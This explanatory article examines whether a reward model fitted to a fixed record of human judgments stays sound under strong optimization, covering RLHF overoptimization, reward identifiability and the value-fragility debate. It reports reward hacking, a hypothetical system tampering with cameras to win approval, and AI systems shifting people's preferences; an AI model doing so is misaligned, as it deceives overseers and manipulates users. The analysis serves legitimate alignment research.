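# Whether a fixed record of human judgment can specify values for a strong optimizer

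## How a fixed record of human judgment becomes a target for optimization

Reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods that turn records of human behavior and judgment into a numerical score, then use it to train or steer a system. Developers use these methods when they want a quality that nobody can write down as a formula, such as the helpfulness of an answer. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common step in building chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

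The approach's weak point is that people judge a limited set of cases, while the system searches a far larger set for whatever scores highest. A high score outside the judged cases may reflect real quality or a scoring mistake that nobody had occasion to notice.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an OpenAI project in which labelers read Reddit posts and picked the better of two summaries, 64,832 times in all. One network learned to predict the picks, and a second learned by trial and error to write summaries that the first scored highly. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Optimizing much harder against an earlier version of the scoring network produced summaries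 that the labelers liked less.

The comparisons in such a project form a static record, a set of human judgments that stays fixed while the optimization runs. Stiennon and colleagues collected theirs in batches and retrained in between, so their record was static only within each run. The true reward is the function that would score outcomes as the people concerned value them. Nobody observes it directly, so engineers fit a learned reward to the record and optimize that instead. Many papers call the learned reward the proxy reward, and the network that computes it is the reward model.

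### Demonstrations, comparisons and logged reactions

Demonstrations are examples of people doing the task. The simplest way to use them is imitation, which involves no reward and copies the bad examples along with the good. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrators were pursuing some reward, perhaps imperfectly, and looks for a reward function that rates their recorded behavior as good or nearly the best available. That function can also score actions that no demonstrator took.

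Comparisons ask less of people, since a person who could not write a good summary may still recognize one. To turn them into a reward, most researchers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a a score r(a), and makes the probability that a person prefers a to b depend on the difference between the scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

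The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(a) − r(b). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, this is logistic regression on reward differences, and adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A learned reward of 7 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores.

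Logged reactions, such as clicks, star ratings and upvotes, are by-products of people using a product. An engineer can fit a function that predicts the reaction directly, or convert the log into comparisons. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did the latter in *A Long Way to Go*, using 100,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and treating the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one. Logs are large and easy to collect, but they cover only what the product displayed, and a click is weaker evidence of value than a considered choice.

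### Policies and the distance they travel

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions or answers. For a language model it is the probability of each possible answer to a given prompt. The reference policy is the policy before optimization, which for Stiennon and colleagues was a model that had learned to imitate human summaries. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the optimized policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. One draws answers y from π and averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

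KL = average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If a policy gives only answers from a set that the reference policy would draw from one time in a hundred, and keeps their relative proportions, its divergence from the reference policy is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

The plainest way to optimize is best-of-n: draw n answers from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest learned reward. The usual formula for the distance this covers is

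KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound rather than an equality. It is nearly exact when single answers are so improbable that the n draws hardly ever contain a duplicate, as with long texts. With only two possible answers, equally likely, the true divergence can never pass log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit.

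Reinforcement learning changes the policy through many small updates. It usually maximizes the learned reward r minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), so a small β means strong optimization of the reward. Stiennon and colleagues said the penalty was meant to preserve variety in their model's summaries and to keep them from drifting too far from those the reward model was trained on.

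Optimization pressure is how hard a system maximizes the learned reward, and researchers usually measure it by KL divergence or by the number of candidates searched. The same KL divergence does not mean the same pressure in reinforcement learning as in best-of-n, though. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that reinforcement learning reaches a higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement, and also for the same amount of overoptimization, their term for the harm that occurs when further increases in the learned reward lower the true reward.

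### A worked example: the length of summaries

Suppose raters compare summaries of 50 to 150 words and tend to prefer the longer one because it leaves less out. They choose it 73% of the time when it has 50 extra words and 88% of the time when it has 100. A reward of 0.02 points per word fits these figures exactly. On comparisons that were not used to fit it, it predicts the raters' choices as well as any function could.

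An optimizer that is given this reward and can write up to 5,000 words will write all 5,000. Its text scores 100 points, while the highest-scoring summary in the record scores 3, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts with near certainty that a rater would choose the new text, even though it may well be longer than the post it summarizes.

Suppose a rival reward function also rises by 0.02 points per word up to 150 words, then falls by 0.02 points for each further word. It gives the 5,000-word text a score of −94. The two functions make identical predictions on every comparison in the record and every held-out comparison from the same range. They therefore have the same held-out accuracy, and a million more comparisons of the same kind would not separate them. The reward function is not identifiable from this kind of data, meaning that even an unlimited amount would not narrow the candidates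 to one. Held-out accuracy tests a reward function on the kinds of cases in the record, but the optimizer moves outside that range.

The stronger the optimization, the sooner it leaves the range of typical drafts. Suppose the reference policy writes between 50 and 150 words, with all lengths equally likely, except that one draft in 10,000 runs to 5,000 words. Best-of-16 will pick a 5,000-word draft about once in 600 attempts. Best-of-1,000 will pick one almost 10% of the time, and best-of-50,000 almost certainly will. The change is just as abrupt with a KL penalty. The ideal policy writes 5,000 words in 1.3% of cases at β = 20 and in 64% at β = 10. An engineer who tested β = 20 and found it harmless would have little warning of what happens at β = 10.

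Real reward models show a milder version of this. Singhal and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on several preference datasets, including one of human judgments of answers to open-ended questions. On that dataset, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) during reinforcement learning. When they compared only answers of similar length, just 2% of the gain in learned reward remained. On the Stack Exchange data 53% remained, probably because the answers there were already close to the length limit. Longer answers can be more informative, and 230 tokens is far short of 5,000 words, so the result is stronger evidence of reliance on a crude correlate of quality than of outright damage. Stiennon and colleagues measured that reliance directly. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but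 the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Held-out accuracy is still useful. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a benchmark of new prompts, then used each to choose the best of 16 answers on other tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87. But best-of-16 is weak optimization, which stays within 1.8 nats of the reference policy. With reinforcement learning, the benchmark identified only the poor reward models. The decent and good ones led to much the same result, and some top scorers did badly when their base model differed from the policy's. Malik and colleagues concluded that high accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

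*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a learned reward's accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. Because a real person's true reward can't be computed, the experiments used another reward model, called a gold reward model, in the human's place. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. The correlation also depended on which pairs of answers the test included. For reinforcement learning, the most predictive pairs compared an answer near the top of the gold ranking with a middling one, while for best-of-n they compared a middling answer with a poor one. The harder the optimization, the more it matters whether the learned reward is right about unusually good answers, and an ordinary record holds few of these. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin,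 Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that during training the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, which may be quite unlike those in a benchmark.

### The question, and what "strong" means

Suppose we fit a learned reward to a fixed record of human judgments, and an optimizer then keeps raising that reward, moving further from the reference policy, with no new judgments along the way. Does the true reward keep rising, or at least not fall? If it does fall, can a better record or a more cautious reward prevent this at every level of optimization pressure, or only delay it? A delay would still be very useful to an engineer who knows when to stop, but much less useful to someone who hopes to write human values down once and hand them to a system of unlimited ability.

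An optimizer is strong relative to the record when it can find and select high-scoring options that the reference policy would rarely or never produce, so that the record holds little evidence about them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, also describes optimization moving from the region where learned and true reward agree into regions with few training examples.

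Long training does not automatically make an optimizer strong in this sense. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies gradient-based training in a simplified setting with a single prompt and exact gradients. It proves that if the learned reward is wrong only about answers that are improbable enough at the start, training on it for a limited time gives almost the same result as training on the true reward. The starting probability allowed for those answers shrinks exponentially as training time grows, so for a fixed set of errors the guarantee eventually no longer applies. The guarantee also does not cover an optimizer that does not have to start from likely answers, such as a search program that can construct the 5,000-word text directly.

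### Three causes of failure and three remedies

One cause is that there are too few judgments. With ten comparisons in the summary example, chance alone could make raters seem to prefer short summaries. More comparisons help, but slowly. Each doubling raised the accuracy of Stiennon and colleagues' reward models by about 1.1%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats the number of comparisons and the KL budget as jointly determining how well the optimized policy does.

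A record can be large and still contain nothing about the options that matter, as when a million comparisons all involve texts of 50 to 150 words. The remedy is better coverage, meaning that the record contains more of the situations and choices that a given policy would produce. A few dozen comparisons with 1,000-word and 5,000-word texts would have exposed the linear reward at once, but somebody has to know to vary length. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, note that covering every possible response is infeasible because the number of responses grows exponentially with their length. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^450 different strings of 150 words.

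Pessimism is a way to keep the optimizer out of the gaps without filling them. It scores each option by a low estimate of its reward, so that options with little data behind them look worse. Xiong and colleagues subtract from the fitted reward a term that grows with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data rather than from disagreement or noise among the people who judged. In the example, a large enough deduction for every word beyond 150 would stop the optimizer near 150 words. The method depends on the system recognizing which options are unfamiliar. Its drawback is that if readers would have liked 200 words best, they will not get them.

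The remaining cause is that the judgments themselves are wrong. Raters may have skimmed, mistaken length for thoroughness, and chosen a longer summary when a careful reading would have led them to prefer the shorter one. Random mistakes average out as comparisons accumulate, and so does some ordinary disagreement, which is common: the OpenAI researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of summary pairs. A bias that the raters share does not average out, because more comparisons from the same people reinforce it and broader coverage extends it to new cases. Pessimism doesn't protect against it either, since the error occurs where data are plentiful and the estimated uncertainty is low.

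## Arguments over whether human values can be read off a finite record

In the summary example, two reward functions matched every judgment in the record and disagreed by 194 points about a 5,000-word text. AI researchers and philosophers have argued for nearly two decades over whether that is a quirk of such examples or the normal condition of a reward learned from people. The pessimistic case has four premises:

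1. A record contains a finite number of human judgments about a finite number of cases.
2. Many reward functions agree with all of those judgments and disagree with one another about other cases.
3. A strong optimizer chooses options with extreme scores, and the functions tend to disagree about such options.
4. Nothing in the record, or in the process of fitting a function to it, ensures that the fitted function is right about them.

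If all four are true, a strong optimizer will act on scores that no evidence supports. Its errors won't cancel out, because maximization tends to select options that the learned reward overrates. If 1,000 unfamiliar options are equally good, and the learned reward misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point, the top-scoring option will look about 3.2 points better than it is. That mistake does no harm, because the options are equally good. The argument is alarming only if options that score well by mistake are also often terrible.

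### Why a small omission might be costly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that leaving out a single part of human value could make the future almost worthless. He doesn't think this is true of every part, but he thinks it is true of more than one. He imagines minds that have almost all of human value and lack one part. A mind without boredom would find the best single experience and replay it forever. A mind that knew which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real, would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. Yudkowsky also describes an optimizer that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he isn't sure that is possible.

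Yudkowsky's later LessWrong article *Complexity of value* applies the idea to learning. It concerns an AI that can't consult people again once it is built, like an optimizer with a fixed record. Yudkowsky argues that factual reasoning has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Natural selection could therefore train our ancestors on questions about fruit and snakes and produce minds that later worked out general relativity. He thinks value has no such core, so a system that gives good answers to a varied set of moral problems may still fail on one unlike any of them.

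Yudkowsky imagines trying to teach an AI what "worthwhile happiness" means. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny algorithms receiving high rewards. After some explanation and several labeled datasets, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and after more explanation, a person living in a simulation. Each correction involves something that the earlier answers did not imply. Using illustrative figures, he suggests that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might produce 0% of the possible value instead of 95%.

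The article also gives an example of how ordinary experience can hide an omission. A little more freedom often makes people a little happier, so a weak optimizer of happiness might well promote freedom. A powerful one would get more happiness from many brains set to maximum pleasure. A record in which freedom and happiness rise together can't show which the raters cared about, and a weak optimizer wouldn't reveal the difference either.

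Yudkowsky's case that value cannot be compressed into a simple rule is less convincing. He points out that most 1,000-byte strings cannot be described much more briefly, but human values are not a random string. He concedes that no single proof rules out every proposed simplification.

*Value fragility and AI takeover*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), defines fragility more broadly, as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. On that definition, one person's values may be fragile relative to another's. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness and minimize suffering, and negative utilitarians, who care mainly about suffering. The two groups are alike in most ways, but extreme optimization of the first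 group's values would lead toward a universe of bliss, and of the second group's toward an empty one.

### Why a complete record might not be enough

The problem may not depend on the record being finite, as Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano thinks the general problem remains wide open.

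A perfect model of someone's behavior also reproduces their mistakes. To do better than the person, a system must discard those mistakes, but accurate prediction doesn't identify them. Two models can predict exactly the same choices even if one treats a habit of skimming as a mistake and the other treats it as a preference for saving time. Other researchers later turned this problem into a no-free-lunch theorem. In practice, engineers usually assume that people choose somewhat randomly, with a bias toward better options, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano accepts that such assumptions work in narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city.

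Better models of human error help where researchers know what kind of error to expect. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) infer goals from both successful and failed behavior by assuming that people plan a little, act, and then plan again. A dead end can then count as poor planning instead of evidence that the person wanted to go there. But this assumption about planning comes from the researchers, and the record of behavior alone would not have supplied it.

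Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, responds to the same difficulty in *Human Compatible* (2019) by arguing that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain about what they are, and treat human behavior as its main evidence about them. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts. It also has a reason to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence that it was about to do something they dislike.

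A static record removes much of the advantage of being uncertain about the reward. Suppose a machine gives 51% probability to a reward that rises with every word and 49% to a rival reward. If it can ask a reader about a 5,000-word summary, it can learn which reward is correct from one clear answer. If it can't ask and it maximizes the average of the two rewards, it writes 5,000 words, because the average is 4.9 points at that length and 3 points at 150 words. Uncertainty doesn't make the machine cautious unless it can also ask questions or has some form of pessimism built in.

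### The case that learners fill the gaps well

Critics of the pessimistic argument can accept that many reward functions fit any record but argue that a learner is more likely to end up with some of them than others. Every learning method has inductive biases, which are tendencies to extend the data in some ways rather than others. Infinitely many curves pass through a given set of points, but a program biased toward smooth curves may fill the gaps quite well. If neural networks tend to extend human judgments roughly as people would, gaps in the record do much less harm.

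Quintin Pope takes this view in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He expects AI systems to fall within a small, human-like part of the space of possible minds, partly because their training data resemble what humans learn from. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Pope add that children pick up their society's values within a few years, so those values cannot be very complex.

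The human record also includes more than the comparisons used to fine-tune a reward model. A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on an enormous body of human writing, and its scores draw on that writing too. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) looked for moral knowledge in four language models without giving them human moral labels. They used Internal Coherence Maximization, an algorithm that searches for labels that fit together according to the model. Across three benchmark datasets, it outperformed every pretrained and chatbot baseline they tried. This supports the idea that pretraining already contains a good deal of human moral judgment, but it is less informative about options that no person has described.

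Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, disputes the inference that human values are easy to learn because innate human drives are simple. He notes that a reward model learns adult preferences, which differ from innate drives. An adult's sense of humor, for example, has little in common with the brain mechanism that makes a baby laugh. Byrnes says he might agree that a reward model captures adult preferences well, but he wants a direct argument for it. He also points out that Pope and Belrose's optimistic essay relies on features of today's language models and would not apply to powerful systems that learn very differently.

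Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, responds to the view of MIRI's writers that it is a major difficulty to specify a function that tells valuable outcomes from worthless ones, in part because human value is complex. GPT-4 already seemed to follow directions and stay within moral limits fairly well, and Barnett expected that developers would soon have such a function with roughly human-level judgment. He does not accuse MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand people. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or say nothing, but the function he has in mind could in principle give a value for any outcome, and an engineer could connect it to an optimizer.

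Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether an AI system's values have to match human values exactly. People's values differ, and would probably still differ after long reflection. One person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. "Human values" therefore cover a region, and a future controlled by a system with values inside that region may be no worse than one controlled by other people. Grace thinks machine learning could learn values in that region because its errors are usually small and shrink with more data. She can't think of a disastrous value system that is close enough to ours to result from good training.

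She also objects to Yudkowsky's examples. She compares removing boredom altogether to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might make that mistake, but image generators that learn from photographs almost never do. On her account, fragility is a problem for someone who writes values down by hand, and it tells us little about a system that learns them from many examples.

### Whether a good predictor has a good maximum

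Nate Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, replied that nobody disputed AI would be able to work out what people want. He said the hard part is getting it to care. Pope answered in the comments that Soares had misread the essay. Pope and Belrose had argued that human values are easy for a network to learn and connect to its decisions, so a system would become aligned before it could destroy civilization.

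That dispute is about what goals a system acquires during training. Barnett's proposal would face a separate problem even if the optimizer pursued the learned reward perfectly, because a reward function can predict human verdicts very well and still give its highest score to something awful.

Where the error occurs matters more here than its size. If the learned reward is within e points of the true reward on every option the optimizer can reach, then the option it chooses is at most 2e points worse than the best one, because the chosen option can be overrated by at most e and the best one underrated by at most e. This limit holds however hard the optimizer searches. This is the situation in which Grace's optimism is justified. *On the fragility of values*, an essay on LessWrong, reaches the compatible conclusion that values are fairly robust once they have been fully spelled out, but fragile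 while they are still being defined.

An ordinary accuracy test can't establish that bound. A function that is right 99.9% of the time can be wildly wrong in the remaining 0.1%, and a maximizer will choose from those cases if they have the highest scores. More data of the same kind can lower the average error without reducing the worst error. Grace's claim that errors shrink with data is true of the average under fairly ordinary conditions, but her conclusion holds against a strong optimizer only if the worst error shrinks too.

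Her comparison with faces has the same weakness. An image generator produces pictures that resemble its training photographs, much as a reference policy produces typical answers. A strong optimizer is closer to a search through all possible images for the one that a recognition program scores highest. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tried this in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), using image classifiers that were good at recognizing photographs. They obtained patterns that looked like noise or abstract textures to people, but the classifiers labeled them as familiar objects with near certainty.

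Perfectly predicting what people would say isn't enough either, if they can see only part of the outcome. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, then picks the actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The system can correctly predict both the camera images and the viewers' approval and still choose a disaster, because the viewers are judging the images rather than what actually happened.

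So predicting human verdicts accurately is still different from having a good maximum, but how much the difference matters in practice depends on the optimizer. Choosing the best of 16 ordinary drafts rarely exposes a model's worst errors. Grace argues that real systems may never resemble perfect maximizers, which are computationally impossible, and that companies would have reason to avoid building anything close to one if doing so tended to cause harm. A system can reliably tidy a house without searching for strange new ways to make the house count as tidy. These are good reasons to doubt that strong optimization is inevitable, but they don't show that a fixed reward would remain safe under it. Barnett himself lists that problem as a separate difficulty, under the name "edge instantiation".

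### Options on which no verdict exists yet

Both sides so far assume that people have a preference about each new option, whether or not a learner can work out what it is. Christiano raises the possibility that they don't when he says progress in cognitive science might show that his question was not well defined. Some researchers have since made that possibility central to their arguments.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue against treating human values as a set of preferences that a single utility function can represent. One reason is that preferences may be incomplete. A person can fail to prefer either of two options without regarding them as equally good. For example, someone may be unable to choose between careers in law and music, and still be unable to choose if the law salary rises slightly, even though they would prefer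 the higher salary. If they had valued the two careers equally, the raise would have settled the choice.

A record of forced choices can make options that a person cannot rank look equally good. The person might choose music over law half the time at either of two salaries, but nearly always choose the better-paid law job over the worse-paid one. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce those choices, because the even splits require all three options to have the same score, while the last comparison requires the two law jobs to have different scores. A fitting program will return scores anyway, probably with the better-paid law job a little ahead of music, and an optimizer will treat that lead as a real preference. An engineer can spot the misfit if the record contains all three comparisons, but if it contains only music against law at one salary, the choices look like an ordinary tie.

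Preferences can also change, sometimes because of what the system does. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues study this with a mathematical model in which an AI's actions can alter a person's reward function. They show that training methods that assume fixed preferences may reward a system for influencing people in ways those people would not want. They also compare eight possible definitions of aligned behavior and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

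A reader might dislike political arguments in January, spend six months using a recommender that supplies plenty of them, and enjoy nothing else by July. The recommender did badly if judged by the reader's January preferences, but well if judged by the July ones. More data from January would describe the January preferences more precisely, but it wouldn't show which set should count. Judging the system by the July preferences would give it credit for satisfying a taste it created.

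This position has limits, because almost everyone would reject extinction or constant pain, and a person who can't rank law and music can rank either above prison. A partial ranking may therefore be enough to rule out the outcomes that worry Yudkowsky most, without picking a single best future. One reader of Christiano's essay suggested that where a preference is undefined or highly uncertain, an AI should default to preserving the person's ability to choose. That seems sensible, but someone has to add this rule, because the record of past choices doesn't contain it. Russell's proposal needs a similar addition. A question can reveal an existing preference, but if the person forms the preference while answering, the way the machine asks may help determine the result.

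### What each position predicts

If the pessimistic argument is right, true reward should eventually fall as optimization continues, even if the reward model does very well on held-out cases. More judgments of the same kind should delay this fall but not prevent it. Reward models that fit the record equally well should disagree most about the options a strong optimizer selects. Pessimistic optimization should help mainly by keeping the system close to the record, and should therefore sacrifice some of the available improvement.

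The inductive-bias view predicts that larger models with broader pretraining will push the turning point much further away, or remove it. It also predicts that separately trained reward models will extend the same record in similar ways, and that people who see the new options will agree with them. Agreement among the models alone would prove little, since they could share a mistake. Joshua Ashkinaze, Ceren Budak and colleagues (2025) describe a useful kind of test for this, the Deep Value Benchmark. It gives language models human preference data in which a deep value, such as a moral principle, is paired with a superficial feature, so the data alone can't show which one mattered. When the two are later separated, a model's choices depend on its inductive biases.

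If people do not already have a verdict on some of the new options, they should often contradict themselves when a question is repeated or reworded, and their answers should shift after they have lived with the results. Fresh feedback would help less than expected, because it would partly record the effect of the system or the question. Experiments that replace the human with a gold reward model can separate the first two positions but cannot test this one, because a gold reward model gives every answer a definite score.

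## What unlimited data of the same kind would still leave open

Suppose the record grows without limit, so that every frequency in it is exact, but the kind of judgment it contains stays the same. Sampling error disappears, and it no longer matters how much optimization a given number of judgments can support. Several reward functions may still fit the record, as two did in the summary example.

That ambiguity is often harmless, because all the reward functions that fit the judgments lead an optimizer to do the same thing. Trouble usually comes when the functions match in the situation where people made their judgments but differ in the situation where the optimizer acts.

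### Many rewards behind one behavior

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins with an easy version of the problem, in which the demonstrator behaves perfectly and the learner knows what she does in every state. Ng and Russell derived the full set of reward functions that make her behavior optimal, and the set is large.

Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* set out the proof, which starts from the definition of optimal behavior. In each state, the demonstrator's action must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of the states that follow, so values are weighted sums of rewards, and the condition becomes a list of linear inequalities. Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out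 that one of them is always the function that gives zero reward everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

Suppose a worker is either at home or at the office each day and chooses where to be the next day. She always chooses the office. The difference in value between the two places is R(office) − R(home), where R is each place's score, so her behavior is optimal whenever the office scores at least as high as home. Scores of 1 for the office and 0 for home fit her behavior, and so do 1,000 and −50, or 0 and 0.

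The choice between the unequal pairs doesn't matter, because an optimizer given either will get her to the office as quickly as it can, even if the routes change. An optimizer given the all-zero reward may do anything. The problem is more serious when there is a third place. If she could also have gone to the library and never did, her behavior shows that she prefers the office to the library and home, but not which of those two she prefers. If the office closes, some of the reward functions that fit her behavior will rank the library first and others will rank home first.

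Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed behavior beat the alternatives by the widest margin. If scores must lie between −1 and 1, such a rule gives the office 1 and home −1, whether she loves the office or barely prefers it. The rule is a sensible way to avoid the all-zero answer, but the demonstrations are not evidence for it.

### What each kind of record can settle

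*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extended this analysis to several kinds of data. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if they would produce the same record. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if indistinguishable functions always give the same result.

One harmless change is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds a term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

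R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount rate, which makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much. The term added for entering a state cancels the term subtracted for leaving it one step later. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy.

With γ = 0.9, Φ(home) = 0 and Φ(office) = 10, shaping gives the worker 9 extra points for traveling from home to the office and takes away 1 point for each later day there. The discounted deductions add up to 9, so the whole plan gains nothing and an optimizer will behave as it would without the shaping, even though the altered rewards make it look as if she enjoys arriving and dislikes staying. This holds in any environment as long as γ stays the same. If γ changes to 0.5, the same deductions add up to only 1, so the office gains a spurious advantage of 8 points.

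Another kind of ambiguity is harmless only while the environment stays fixed. Suppose the worker can take a bus that reaches the office half the time and otherwise turns back, and that only bus rides earn any reward. A flat reward gives 2 points per ride whatever happens. An outcome-based reward gives 10 points for arriving and −6 for turning back, which also averages 2. Both favor taking the bus over staying home, so no amount of watching her choose will show which one she has. If the bus later arrives only one time in ten, the flat reward still favors taking it, but the outcome-based reward averages −4.4 per ride and favors staying home.

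Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a record leaves open how an action's reward divides among its outcomes, and the odds of those outcomes change, then for any average reward you choose, some reward function fits the record perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. In the bus example, this is possible because there are two scores to choose and two equations to satisfy, one for the old odds and one for the new.

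The theorem is less alarming for small changes than it sounds, because it allows scores of any size. For the average score to be −100 after the bus's reliability falls from 50% to 49%, arriving would have to score about 5,100 points and turning back about −5,100. If all scores lie between −10 and 10, a one-percentage-point fall in reliability can move the average by no more than 0.2. The result also depends on letting the reward vary with an action's outcome.

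Comparisons do better here because raters could compare a ride that arrived with one that turned back. The table lists the main results of Skalse and colleagues for unlimited data from a known environment. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, and a fragment is any part of one.

| Record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Perfect behavior in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
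| Behavior with random errors that are rarer when they cost more | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its outcomes |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories with Bradley–Terry noise | Potential shaping that treats all starting states alike, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Comparisons of fragments with Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Comparisons of fragments without noise | Rewards for impossible steps, the scale of the rewards, and in some environments almost everything except their order |

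Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. If raters always pick the better of two summaries, the record shows how the summaries rank but not how far apart they are. Three summaries scored 10, 9 and 0 would produce the same record as three scored 10, 1 and 0. An optimizer choosing between the middle summary and a coin toss between the best and the worst should take the middle one under the first scores and the coin toss under the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rate at which raters choose the worse summary reveals how far apart the two are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the errors having exactly that form.

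Skalse and colleagues also find that most kinds of record are good enough for computing the best policy in the environment that the data came from. This supports learned rewards, but "unlimited" data here includes endless comparisons of every possible trajectory. A record of 50- to 150-word summaries doesn't qualify, however many comparisons it contains. They note that if the optimizer can reach states very different from those in the record, the learned reward in those states will depend mostly on the learner's inductive biases.

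### Telling preferences from mistakes

These results assume that the learner knows how people turn what they value into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function R combined with a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits, and an observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

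A no-free-lunch theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the observed policy.

A worker who goes to the office every day may like the office and plan well, hate it and reliably choose whatever she likes least, or not care where she is and go out of habit. All three explanations predict the same trips, and each can be extended to match whatever she does elsewhere. Watching an optimal demonstrator in many environments removes much of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Choosing a cautious policy doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the machine follows, its loss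 is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual answer to a no-free-lunch theorem, doesn't tell the learner which explanation is right. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Running an explanation's planner on its reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The habit explanation is about that simple, since it consists of the policy and a reward of zero. The perverse explanation is nearly as simple as the sensible one, because the two differ only by a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner.

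They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to describe human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They give examples but no proof. The argument about the minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it does assume a programming language in which such a change is short.

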